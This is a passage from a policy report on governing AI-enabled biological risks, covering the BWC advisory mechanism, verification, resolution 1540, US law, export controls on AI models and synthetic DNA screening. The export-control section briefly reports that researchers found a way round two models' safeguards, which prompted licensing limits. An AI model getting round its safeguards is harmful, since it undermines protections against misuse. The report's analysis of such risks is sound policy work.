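Each member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year to produce a broad survey of the chosen topics. The survey would then go to a Reporting Committee of 25 scientists serving as individuals rather than as government representatives. The committee would meet twice a year for three days and write a report with findings and recommendations. Both bodies would work by consensus but record minority views, so a scientist could at least dissent without preventing the others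 from reporting their views.

The committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders, for a question that needed specialists. The group would need funding and members' approval through a silence procedure, under which it goes ahead unless a state objects by a deadline. The draft names research institutes, universities, the biological industry and military organisations as sources of committee members. It does not list AI companies, so a temporary group may be the most practical way to bring in people who build frontier models.

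The arrangement borrows from the OPCW, whose 25 advisers also serve in a personal capacity. According to UNIDIR, speakers at an August 2026 meeting on the mechanism's design agreed that it should remain strictly advisory. It would not oblige any state to act on a warning.

AI is an obvious first theme for a scientific advisory body under the Convention. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a two-day simulation of such a body in Trieste, where experts from all five UN regional groups considered the benefits and risks of AI. In practice, the Review Conference would choose the themes by consensus. Even if it chose AI in 2027, the first full report would probably not appear before 2028. Frontier models change too quickly for a yearly report to track each one, but the report could still give governments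 a shared account of what AI changes in biology, which they now lack.

The October 2025 draft would raise the support unit's staff to seven. Delegates agreed in August that the Review Group should report to members every year, with a compilation for each Review Conference. They did not settle what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the damage to a scientist's reputation is a real deterrent.

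### Why consensus is hard

Most delegations broadly support the draft. Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. Shortly before the August meeting, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC and other subjects. But according to the August records, the United States also held out repeatedly. It wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China promotes, and it was the only delegation to decline to join a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the experts.

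The oldest dispute concerns trade. Exporting countries insist on a sovereign right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon, while some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the issues that remained deeply contested after August. This dispute explains why the mechanisms for scientific advice and cooperation advance together. Some states care mostly about the first and others mostly about the second, and delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

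India and Norway drafted a sentence calling on states to keep their trade rules consistent with the convention, "including inter alia" Article X. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States objected that naming Article X without Article III, the ban on transfers, would unbalance the text. France, Germany and Japan took the same side. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted the reference because the passage was about cooperation. India pointed out that every state in its small group could accept the wording. That afternoon, delegates argued over whether a new advisory group on cooperation "may", "should" or "will" report on its subject.

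Member states also disagree about funding. The United States opposed letting the cooperation fund accept contributions from donors that are not member states. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. Some delegations have only one person, who cannot follow five parallel negotiations and then asks for more time when the results reach the main hall.

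For most of the week, Meyer set aside two of the hardest questions: whether the new bodies must work by consensus, and how much power the annual Meeting of States Parties should have over them. Both affect AI directly. If every decision needs unanimity, a single state could stop the scientists from examining a topic it dislikes.

### What goes to the 2027 Review Conference

The Working Group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 with no agreed report and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention has no permanent body to assess science, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He urged them to agree that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). The annual Meeting of States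 Parties follows on 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the Review Conference.

If the group succeeds, the conference will receive draft decisions on the two mechanisms and recommendations on the seven topics. Meyer wants the conference to put some of them into effect immediately. Otherwise, states might spend years on preparations and have to wait for the next Review Conference, in 2032.

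The draft would make only modest progress on verification, because thirty years after the first attempt at a protocol, members would have agreed only on what to discuss. It recommends a further working group, open to all members, to develop measures that may or may not be legally binding. The group would study inspections, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate allegations, and would normally report in 2032. In August the Dutch facilitator won agreement on part of the group's agenda by borrowing the structure of Article I, so the talks would cover forbidden activities, then agents and their quantities, then equipment.

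Bencini warned in August that the process might implode and send members back to where they stood in 2021. Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for another four years of talks, and he has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better. He considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice because it could support work on investigations and the science behind them. The Protocol has nothing like Article X, so the argument over trade would not arise there, but countries that value Article X would have little reason to move.

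### AI as a means of verification

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how the system would work. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advises members to focus less on the proposal's details and more on using the political opening. This advice was sensible because the United States had long been the main obstacle to verification. Eleven months after the speech, however, American delegates in Geneva were raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification text.

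Some of the underlying technology exists in early form. UNIDIR describes VERIBIO, a project at two universities in Hamburg that trains an AI model on the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. If the readings drift from what the model expects, someone may have swapped the strain for one that makes a harmful substance. The project aims to let a company show that it is making what it declared without revealing how. AI could also help analysts search satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) lists such open sources among the tools that negotiators lacked in the 1990s, along with microbial forensics, which traces an organism's origin.

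An alarm only begins the process of verification, however. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate production runs would raise 100 false alarms over 10,000 such runs, and somebody would have to visit the plants or study their records to clear them. The BWC has nobody with the right to do that. A state with a secret programme would also keep monitors out of the building where it ran the programme. And because Article I's prohibition depends on purpose, even a perfect reading of a tank's contents may not settle whether its owner has broken the treaty.

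Revill sees a gap between what is technically possible and what members are willing to count as verification. AI might help on the technical side by making checks cheaper and less intrusive, but it cannot make members consent to them. "Everyone can trust" is also a demanding standard for a system that one government builds and the others cannot fully examine.

### Whether an agreement on AI is realistic

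In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, James Lewis argues that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are premature. Leaders would first have to share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. They would also have to agree that the danger calls for joint action, and Lewis sees little sign of such agreement in Beijing or Moscow. The talks would have to be small, because each extra participant makes agreement harder. He considers the UN the wrong place to start and suspects that China might enter talks mainly to slow American progress. He proposes amending existing non-proliferation agreements instead.

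Lewis also argues that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use", so AI does little to change why states and terrorists avoid them. This is the weakest part of his case. Few of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial found even a harmless virus easy to make. He claims that almost nobody has used such weapons, but leaves out Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The difficulty of controlling a biological weapon may also deter an army more than it deters a small group that does not care who falls ill.

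His political argument is much stronger, and the Working Group's record mostly supports it. Four years of talks among nearly all the world's governments have run into trouble over the word "may". The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* also asks whether legally binding treaties among all states are still the right model. In 2022, Greg Koblentz, whose work the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation presents, proposed that smaller groups of willing countries cooperate on biological risks.

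The best reply to Lewis is that the states in Geneva already have the ban they need and are not negotiating an AI treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and covers weapons that AI helps to design. The states lack advice, staff and some means of checking compliance, but all of these can be added without Beijing and Washington first agreeing on how to regulate AI models. This approach fits Lewis's own preference for building on existing agreements. A shared sense of danger is also possible. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* suggests that open-source biology models could push rivals to cooperate, because the risks "belong to no individual state" and threaten them all.

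That last hope remains unproven, and it did not prevent arguments about export licences in August. Lewis is probably right that a new treaty on AI and biological weapons is out of reach for now. The December report still matters, because a committee of 25 scientists is a far smaller request than a treaty, and governments have come close to agreeing on the committee.

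## Criminal law and export controls

Article IV of the BWC makes each member government responsible for stopping biological weapons work on its own territory. The few states outside the convention have made no such commitment. Terrorist groups and individual biologists don't sign treaties, so governments use criminal law to punish their actions and export controls to let officials stop sensitive goods and knowledge from leaving the country. Legislators wrote most of these laws for pathogens and laboratory equipment, and are only now trying to adapt them to AI.

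### What resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan admitted on television to passing weapons technology abroad. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes the resolution binding.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to refuse to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to prohibit them by law from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. To prevent proliferation, states must account for sensitive materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports, which includes checking who will ultimately use an item.

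The resolution defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so the term covers companies as well as terrorist cells. The duty to control "related materials" is harder to apply to AI. The term means materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons the resolution covers and that fall under a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. A biology model therefore counts only if one of these already covers it. The resolution recommends control lists but does not provide one, and it calls for "appropriate effective" laws without defining that phrase.

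A committee of the Council's members follows up. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent organisation that monitors the Council, 185 states have sent a first report. The other eight are more than twenty years late. Sending a report is weak evidence of enforcement. The BWC ISU (2022), the convention's support unit, cited figures in which the committee had found evidence of only 50% of the possible measures against biological weapons, compared with 58% for chemical and 61% for nuclear weapons. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a UN newsletter, counts export control laws in six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

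The committee cannot punish anyone. It writes to governments, offers to find them help and has issued a voluntary guide to export controls. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Russia wants the experts under the committee's strict direction, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. The United States also complains that one Council member has kept them away from regional meetings. The Council could impose sanctions on a state that ignored the resolution, but any permanent member could veto them.

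The committee must complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027. The review would be a natural occasion to discuss whether AI models and design files count as "related materials".

### The American ban and its reach over AI

The United States made violating the BWC's prohibition a crime through the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. Its main provision, 18 U.S.C. 175, allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, acquires, keeps or transfers a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. Attempts, threats and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentence. A lesser offence carries a maximum of ten years, and prosecutors need only show that someone knowingly possessed an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified.

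Section 175 is not limited to listed agents. The statute's definition of a biological agent includes engineered and synthesised material, so it would cover a harmful organism designed with the help of AI, even if the organism was previously unknown to any government.

The Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of roughly 60 agents and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. A laboratory must register before it may hold anything on the list, and everyone with access must first pass an FBI security check. The laboratory must keep an inventory, report any theft, loss or release, and obtain approval before it transfers an agent to another registered laboratory. Inspectors visit laboratories, and officials can fine them or withdraw their registration. Unregistered possession is a crime. The rules extend to some genetic material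 from listed agents, but only to the physical molecules, not to a computer file that describes a sequence or a model that could generate one.

A person who used AI to plan an attack would be in much the same legal position as one who used a library. A conviction for attempt requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime. Talking to a chatbot would probably not be a substantial step by itself, though the transcript could be strong evidence of intent once the user began to collect materials. A lone user could not be guilty of conspiring with the chatbot, because a conspiracy requires a second person.

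The developer is much harder to prosecute. It possesses no biological agent, and to convict it of aiding the crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that it meant to help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering terrorists the same service as everybody else. Two other federal crimes are closer to what a model does. One is teaching somebody to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the learner intends to use it in a violent crime. The other is giving material support, which can include training and expert advice, while knowing or intending that it will help in certain crimes, including violations of section 175.

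Both depend on knowledge or intent. A company that learned of a user's plan and kept answering would be at serious risk of prosecution, but carelessness about safeguards would not be enough. Monitoring users may therefore give a company the knowledge that makes it liable, while a company that publishes a model for download usually will not learn what people do with it. The newer AI laws address whether developers should have safety duties regardless of what they know.

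### How an export licence works

A manufacturer that wants to sell a fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, to a company abroad first checks its government's control list. Such lists define items by technical parameters, so whether a fermenter is controlled depends on details such as its size (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, 2026). If the fermenter matches the list's description, the manufacturer applies for a licence.

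Officials then examine the buyer, the stated purpose and the chance that somebody will divert the machine to another use. They may ask the buyer for a signed undertaking. They can approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. For low-risk trade, many governments offer general licences, which let a company ship without applying each time as long as it keeps records and meets the conditions.

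Under catch-all controls, an item that is not on a control list can still need a licence if it is going to a weapons programme or a restricted buyer. Controls also apply to technology, so emailing a design abroad can be an export. Under US rules, showing the design to a foreign colleague in the next office can also be an export.

Companies and licensing officials have begun to use AI for some of this work, with mixed results. Smith and colleagues report that public chatbots often misclassify a product when given the control lists and a description of it, because they lose track of conditions and exceptions.

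The Australia Group coordinates export control lists for biology and chemistry. It began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly with materials bought from Western companies, and now includes 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Its biological lists cover pathogens and toxins that affect people, animals and plants, along with dual-use equipment and some related technology and software. The group is informal and not based on a treaty, and each member issues its own licences. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Otherwise the buyer could simply order from a competitor in another member country.

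In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went beyond the Australia Group's lists by imposing licence requirements on exports of certain advanced flow cytometers, which measure cells one by one, and certain mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight. BIS cited AI as a reason. It was concerned that the machines generate large, high-quality biological datasets, which a rival could use to train biology models. Neither machine produces pathogens, and training a biology model is many steps removed from making a weapon. Both machines are also standard tools in drug discovery.

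### Controls on the models themselves

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation. The administration never enforced the rule.

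Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than the rule had. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not mention. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered any access to the Mythos and Fable models by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The concern was cyberattacks, since researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

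The letter's legal basis was doubtful. BIS had advised companies in three opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. One customer sued. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and later withdrew the controls, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. No court had to decide whether the letter was lawful, and a future administration might use a similar one to address biological risks. Its legal argument might be stronger, because such letters can cover activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, as Just Security notes.

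On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Some of the biomedical technologies concern disease-causing microorganisms. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, which would need an export licence.

荣 (2026) writes in a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, that exports of a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), or ranked among the world's ten best. A model trained on the state's most sensitive data could not be exported at all.

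| | US rule, January 2025 | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Two named model families | 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents |
| Use through a website or programming interface | Not covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Models already public | Exempt | Not at issue, since both were closed | Exempt |
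| What happened | Never enforced; rescission announced in May 2025 | Withdrawn within weeks | Consultation closed on 15 November 2026; exporters must register transfers until a final list takes effect |

China's commerce ministry justified the AI controls partly by warning that "non-state actors" might obtain tools for attacking critical systems, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft is poorly designed for that purpose, because it applies when a company sells its technology, licenses it for use abroad or passes into foreign ownership, and not when a criminal uses a Chinese chatbot in a browser. 荣 traces the policy largely to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, which suggests that Beijing is at least as worried about losing valuable companies as about misuse.

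### Files that anyone can copy and agents that nobody has listed

Officials can hold a fermenter at a port, but they cannot recall copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. The exemptions for public models reflect this limit, so the controls apply only to models that their owners already keep private. In 荣's example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both exceed two trillion parameters, but the Chinese controls would apply to the closed ERNIE and not to the openly released Kimi. Future open releases would also face little obstacle, since the ministry promises them automatic licences almost as soon as the company files.

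Thresholds based on size are an even worse fit for biology models. Evo 2, a leading biology model that the Arc Institute and its partners released openly in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train. Each figure is about 2% of the corresponding Chinese threshold. To control biology models, a regulator would have to define them by their training data or capabilities, and neither the American rule nor the set of published Chinese thresholds does that.

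Lists of organisms name agents that scientists already know, and the Australia Group adds new ones only when all its members agree. An AI-assisted design might therefore resemble nothing on the list. Catch-all controls could still apply, but only if the exporter or the government knew what the buyer intended. Section 175 would also apply, although prosecution usually begins after somebody has acted.

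Export controls work better for equipment than for designs, because exporting a fermenter requires a licence whatever the buyer plans to grow in it. Controlling equipment is still valuable because a design is harmless until someone makes it. However, export controls don't apply when someone buys equipment or DNA from a supplier in the same country.

### The complaint from importing countries

Many developing countries have long objected that the Australia Group lets a small number of mostly rich countries decide what everyone else may buy, and that it does so outside the BWC, despite the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X. A refused or delayed licence can set a vaccine plant back by months, and the applicant may never learn the reason.

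Exporting states reply that Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and that they cannot comply without checking their exports. They say they refuse licences only where they see a specific risk of diversion, and that companies would trade less freely if they feared accidentally supplying a weapons programme. Resolution 1540 supports both sides. Its preamble says that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, but also that "goals of peaceful utilization should not be used as a cover for proliferation."

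The exporters have the better legal argument, since a duty not to assist is hard to reconcile with a right to buy without questions. They are less convincing on the practical harm. Refusals are only part of it, and nobody counts the orders that laboratories never place because they expect a long wait. Publishing the refusal rate, and giving buyers the reasons where secrecy allows, would address some of the complaint with little effort.

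AI is changing who objects to export controls. In 2021 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on peaceful technology. China now has advanced technology of its own to protect. SIPRI points out that China applies its export laws to foreign companies that re-export Chinese items, a practice it once criticised the United States for. If the October draft takes effect, a laboratory in a developing country that wants to license a closed Chinese model and run it on its own computers may need Beijing's permission.

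## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening covers purchases that export controls miss, such as a laboratory's order from a supplier in its own country. The supplier checks the customer and the sequence before it makes or ships anything. Many American suppliers have done this voluntarily for more than fifteen years. Since November 2026 the US government has been making screening a condition of federal research money, and a Senate bill would extend the requirement to every customer in the country.

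### Why governments look to suppliers

Synthetic DNA is an ordinary laboratory supply. A biologist uploads a sequence to a company's website, pays, and receives the DNA by post. Nearly all orders are harmless. Before making the DNA, the supplier knows its exact sequence and the customer's name, address and payment details. An AI company may see somebody ask about a pathogen but rarely learns whether that person has a laboratory, and a company that sells a fermenter doesn't know what the buyer will grow in it.

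Screening also works the same way whether the sequence came from a scientist, a public database or an AI model. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), it presented the framework partly as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. (DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids.) Sentinel Bio, a funder, has long championed screening. Writing for Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) still consider synthetic DNA an outstanding place for a control, but they accept that screening could become less robust as technology changes, and they would give it lower priority if it did.

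Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. She points out that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without having it made from scratch, and screening orders does not cover these methods.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university researcher orders the gene for an enzyme that breaks down plant fibre. The supplier first checks the customer. Under the 2024 framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), it had to establish identity for every order: a contact name, an institution, an address and contact details. Confirming identity does not establish legitimacy, meaning a genuine reason to want the material. The supplier had to verify legitimacy only if the order contained a "sequence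 of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

Software then compares the order with a database of sequences of concern. The core of these databases comes from select agent rules and export lists, and newer guidance adds sequences that could make an otherwise unregulated organism harmful. The 2024 framework initially called for comparing stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the framework included changes scheduled for October 2026. The new policy applies to orders of 50 nucleotides or more.

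The plant-fibre gene will almost certainly match nothing, so the company makes it without further review. If the software finds a match, a trained employee examines the order. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share much of their ordinary cell machinery with benign relatives. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk. If the reviewer still has doubts, the company can ask about the project and confirm the answers with the university. A virologist at an established vaccine laboratory should be able to answer most such questions quickly.

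If the answers don't remove the concern, the supplier should refuse the order and report it. The November policy adds a second reporting channel. Suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains that the approved screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST, the US standards institute, will standardise the timelines and procedures. If "flagged" includes every match the software finds, investigators will receive reports of many harmless orders and may start to ignore them.

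Finally, the supplier files the screening results and its exchanges with the customer, which the new policy requires it to keep for at least eight years. Inspectors can use these records to check past decisions, and investigators can use them to trace material after an incident. Because synthetic DNA can change hands after delivery, the government's voluntary 2023 guidance recommended that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern record the transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US health department page.

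### Benchtop machines and divided orders

This procedure works only if a company sees the order. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's laboratory, so the sequence may never reach an outside supplier. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to check who was buying the machines and, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, to build sequence screening into them. The new policy requires the machines to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

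That rule applies to new machines. Gronvall worries about the many already in use. The government encourages trade-in and buy-back schemes for these but doesn't require them. Every recent policy mentions the problem of securing benchtop synthesizers, yet Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

Orders that a customer splits among several suppliers pose a different problem, because each company sees only its own part. More diligence by any one company would not help much. The companies would have to share order information with competitors or a trusted intermediary, but customers regard their sequences as trade secrets. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom 王 also quotes, welcomes the November policy but thinks some of its key wording is vague and that split orders remain a weakness.

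### Fifteen years of American guidance

In 2009 leading suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* lists the protocol's main elements as sequence and customer screening, record keeping, and guidelines for alerting the authorities to problematic orders. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in 2010 with its first guidance, a voluntary best practice for makers of double-stranded DNA.

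HHS revised that guidance in October 2023. The Federal Register (2023) gives several reasons, including that laboratories can readily convert RNA to DNA and back, so it made little sense to screen one more carefully than the other, and that benchtop synthesis machines had become common. The revised guidance was still voluntary, but it covered all types of synthetic nucleic acid and addressed customers and makers of synthesis machines as well as suppliers.

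Later that month President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that led to the framework of April 2024, the first attempt to tie federal funding to screening. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes it as a condition of federal life sciences funding. Recipients could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework, and companies qualified largely by declaring that they did.

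The condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025, but President Donald Trump had rescinded Biden's order in January. On 5 May Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the science policy office 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework.

The deadline passed without a replacement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward at that time as uncertain. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter noting that, more than 400 days after the order, it was unclear whether a new framework existed. The senator asked for an answer by 17 July, and no replacement was publicly known by the end of that month. The administration had called for stronger screening but left researchers with less certainty than they had before the order.

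### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It requires both direct recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding to use certified suppliers, called "Adherent Suppliers". These companies send orders to an approved screener, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records.

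The main advance is that NIST will verify the screeners. It will also write the standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. In adversarial tests run by NIST, testers will pose as customers or otherwise probe the system for failures. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training company CITI Program. Manufacturers, DNA makers and resellers can meet the requirements individually or jointly, so a small firm does not have to build its own screening software.

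The penalties are severe for a purchasing rule. An offender can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, which allows triple damages and lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds. A university could most easily protect itself by blocking unapproved suppliers in its purchasing system, which would probably improve compliance more than repeatedly reminding individual scientists.

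The timetable looks tight. 王 reports that the government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it would take full effect on about 11 October 2027. NIST must finish its standards and verify screeners before HHS can list suppliers that use those screeners, and only then can laboratories comply. Yet NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST's funding is secure. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to either postpone the deadline or leave laboratories with very few approved suppliers.

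### The Senate bill and the open letter

A funding condition does not bind a private company that takes no federal money, and a later president can withdraw it. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned of "policy whiplash" between administrations and urged Congress to write the screening requirement into law. It argued that suppliers would invest in screening only if they expected demand for it to last. It also wanted the condition to cover whole institutions, so that a university could not apply it only to federally funded purchases.

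Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States. The rules would also cover resellers of the machines and foreign companies with American customers, but not American companies that sell only abroad.

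Suppliers would have to screen both sequences and customers. Auditors would check their work and run adversarial tests at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could lose its approved status if it didn't. The Attorney General could sue for an injunction or for damages of up to $500,000 from an individual and $750,000 from a company, with both limits rising with inflation. A large supplier could absorb that amount, but losing approved status would hurt it much more because nobody who receives federal funds could then buy from it.

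To address divided orders, the bill would have suppliers submit information about possible sequences of concern to a shared mechanism run by Commerce or an independent organisation. They would submit it in a form that protects customers' privacy. Commerce would also have to offer help with ambiguous results and review the rules at least every two years.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
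|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases does it cover? | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Everyone in the United States |
| How does a supplier qualify? | Largely by its own declaration | By using a screener that NIST has verified and meeting the other duties | By passing audits and random tests |
| What does a breach cost? | Chiefly sales to funded laboratories | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, liability for false claims | Damages of up to $750,000, loss of approved status |
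| Who can undo it? | The president | The president | Only Congress |
| Position in early December 2026 | Replaced | Phasing in until October 2027 | Not passed |

The bill doesn't specify how long suppliers must keep records or when they must report a suspicious order, although Commerce could presumably settle both in its rules. One enforcement clause refers to a subparagraph that does not exist. The bill would replace earlier federal guidelines only if they were voluntary, so the November policy might remain in force and leave the same suppliers subject to two approval systems.

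Record keeping was one of the two demands in an open letter to Congress on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. The signatories also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

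The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry, which burdens them little and may reduce pressure on their own. The DNA makers' signatures are therefore better evidence that the proposal is workable. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, has made the case publicly in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, covers the same subject. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and extend the merged bill to suppliers' foreign customers. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Congress often attaches measures like these to the annual defence authorization bill. But NTI is aiming for a separate law early in the next Congress, which suggests that it does not expect the fiscal 2027 defence bill to impose screening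 on the whole market.

### Rules outside the United States

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists it among the main international documents. In January 2026, the British government said it would consider making screening mandatory, according to a briefing by ARI (2026).

The European Commission has proposed biotechnology legislation that would require suppliers to screen orders, whether or not their customers receive public money. This makes the proposal closer to S. 3741 than to the White House policy. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve it before it can take effect.

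New Zealand is also developing rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares them with the British, European and American efforts. A small country presumably imports much of its synthetic DNA, so it depends heavily on what foreign suppliers do.

The industry consortium's protocol applies across borders, but only to companies that join. Governments can still use it. *Key Policies*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that California law led the state's two public university systems to set up an online dashboard of suppliers that meet the consortium's criteria. Unlike the 2024 federal framework, the law does not explicitly mention companies that make synthesis machines.

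The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. This one could still help a supplier with customers in several countries, because one set of procedures might satisfy every country's rules. Hopkins recommends that the United States align its rules with ISO's for a similar reason.

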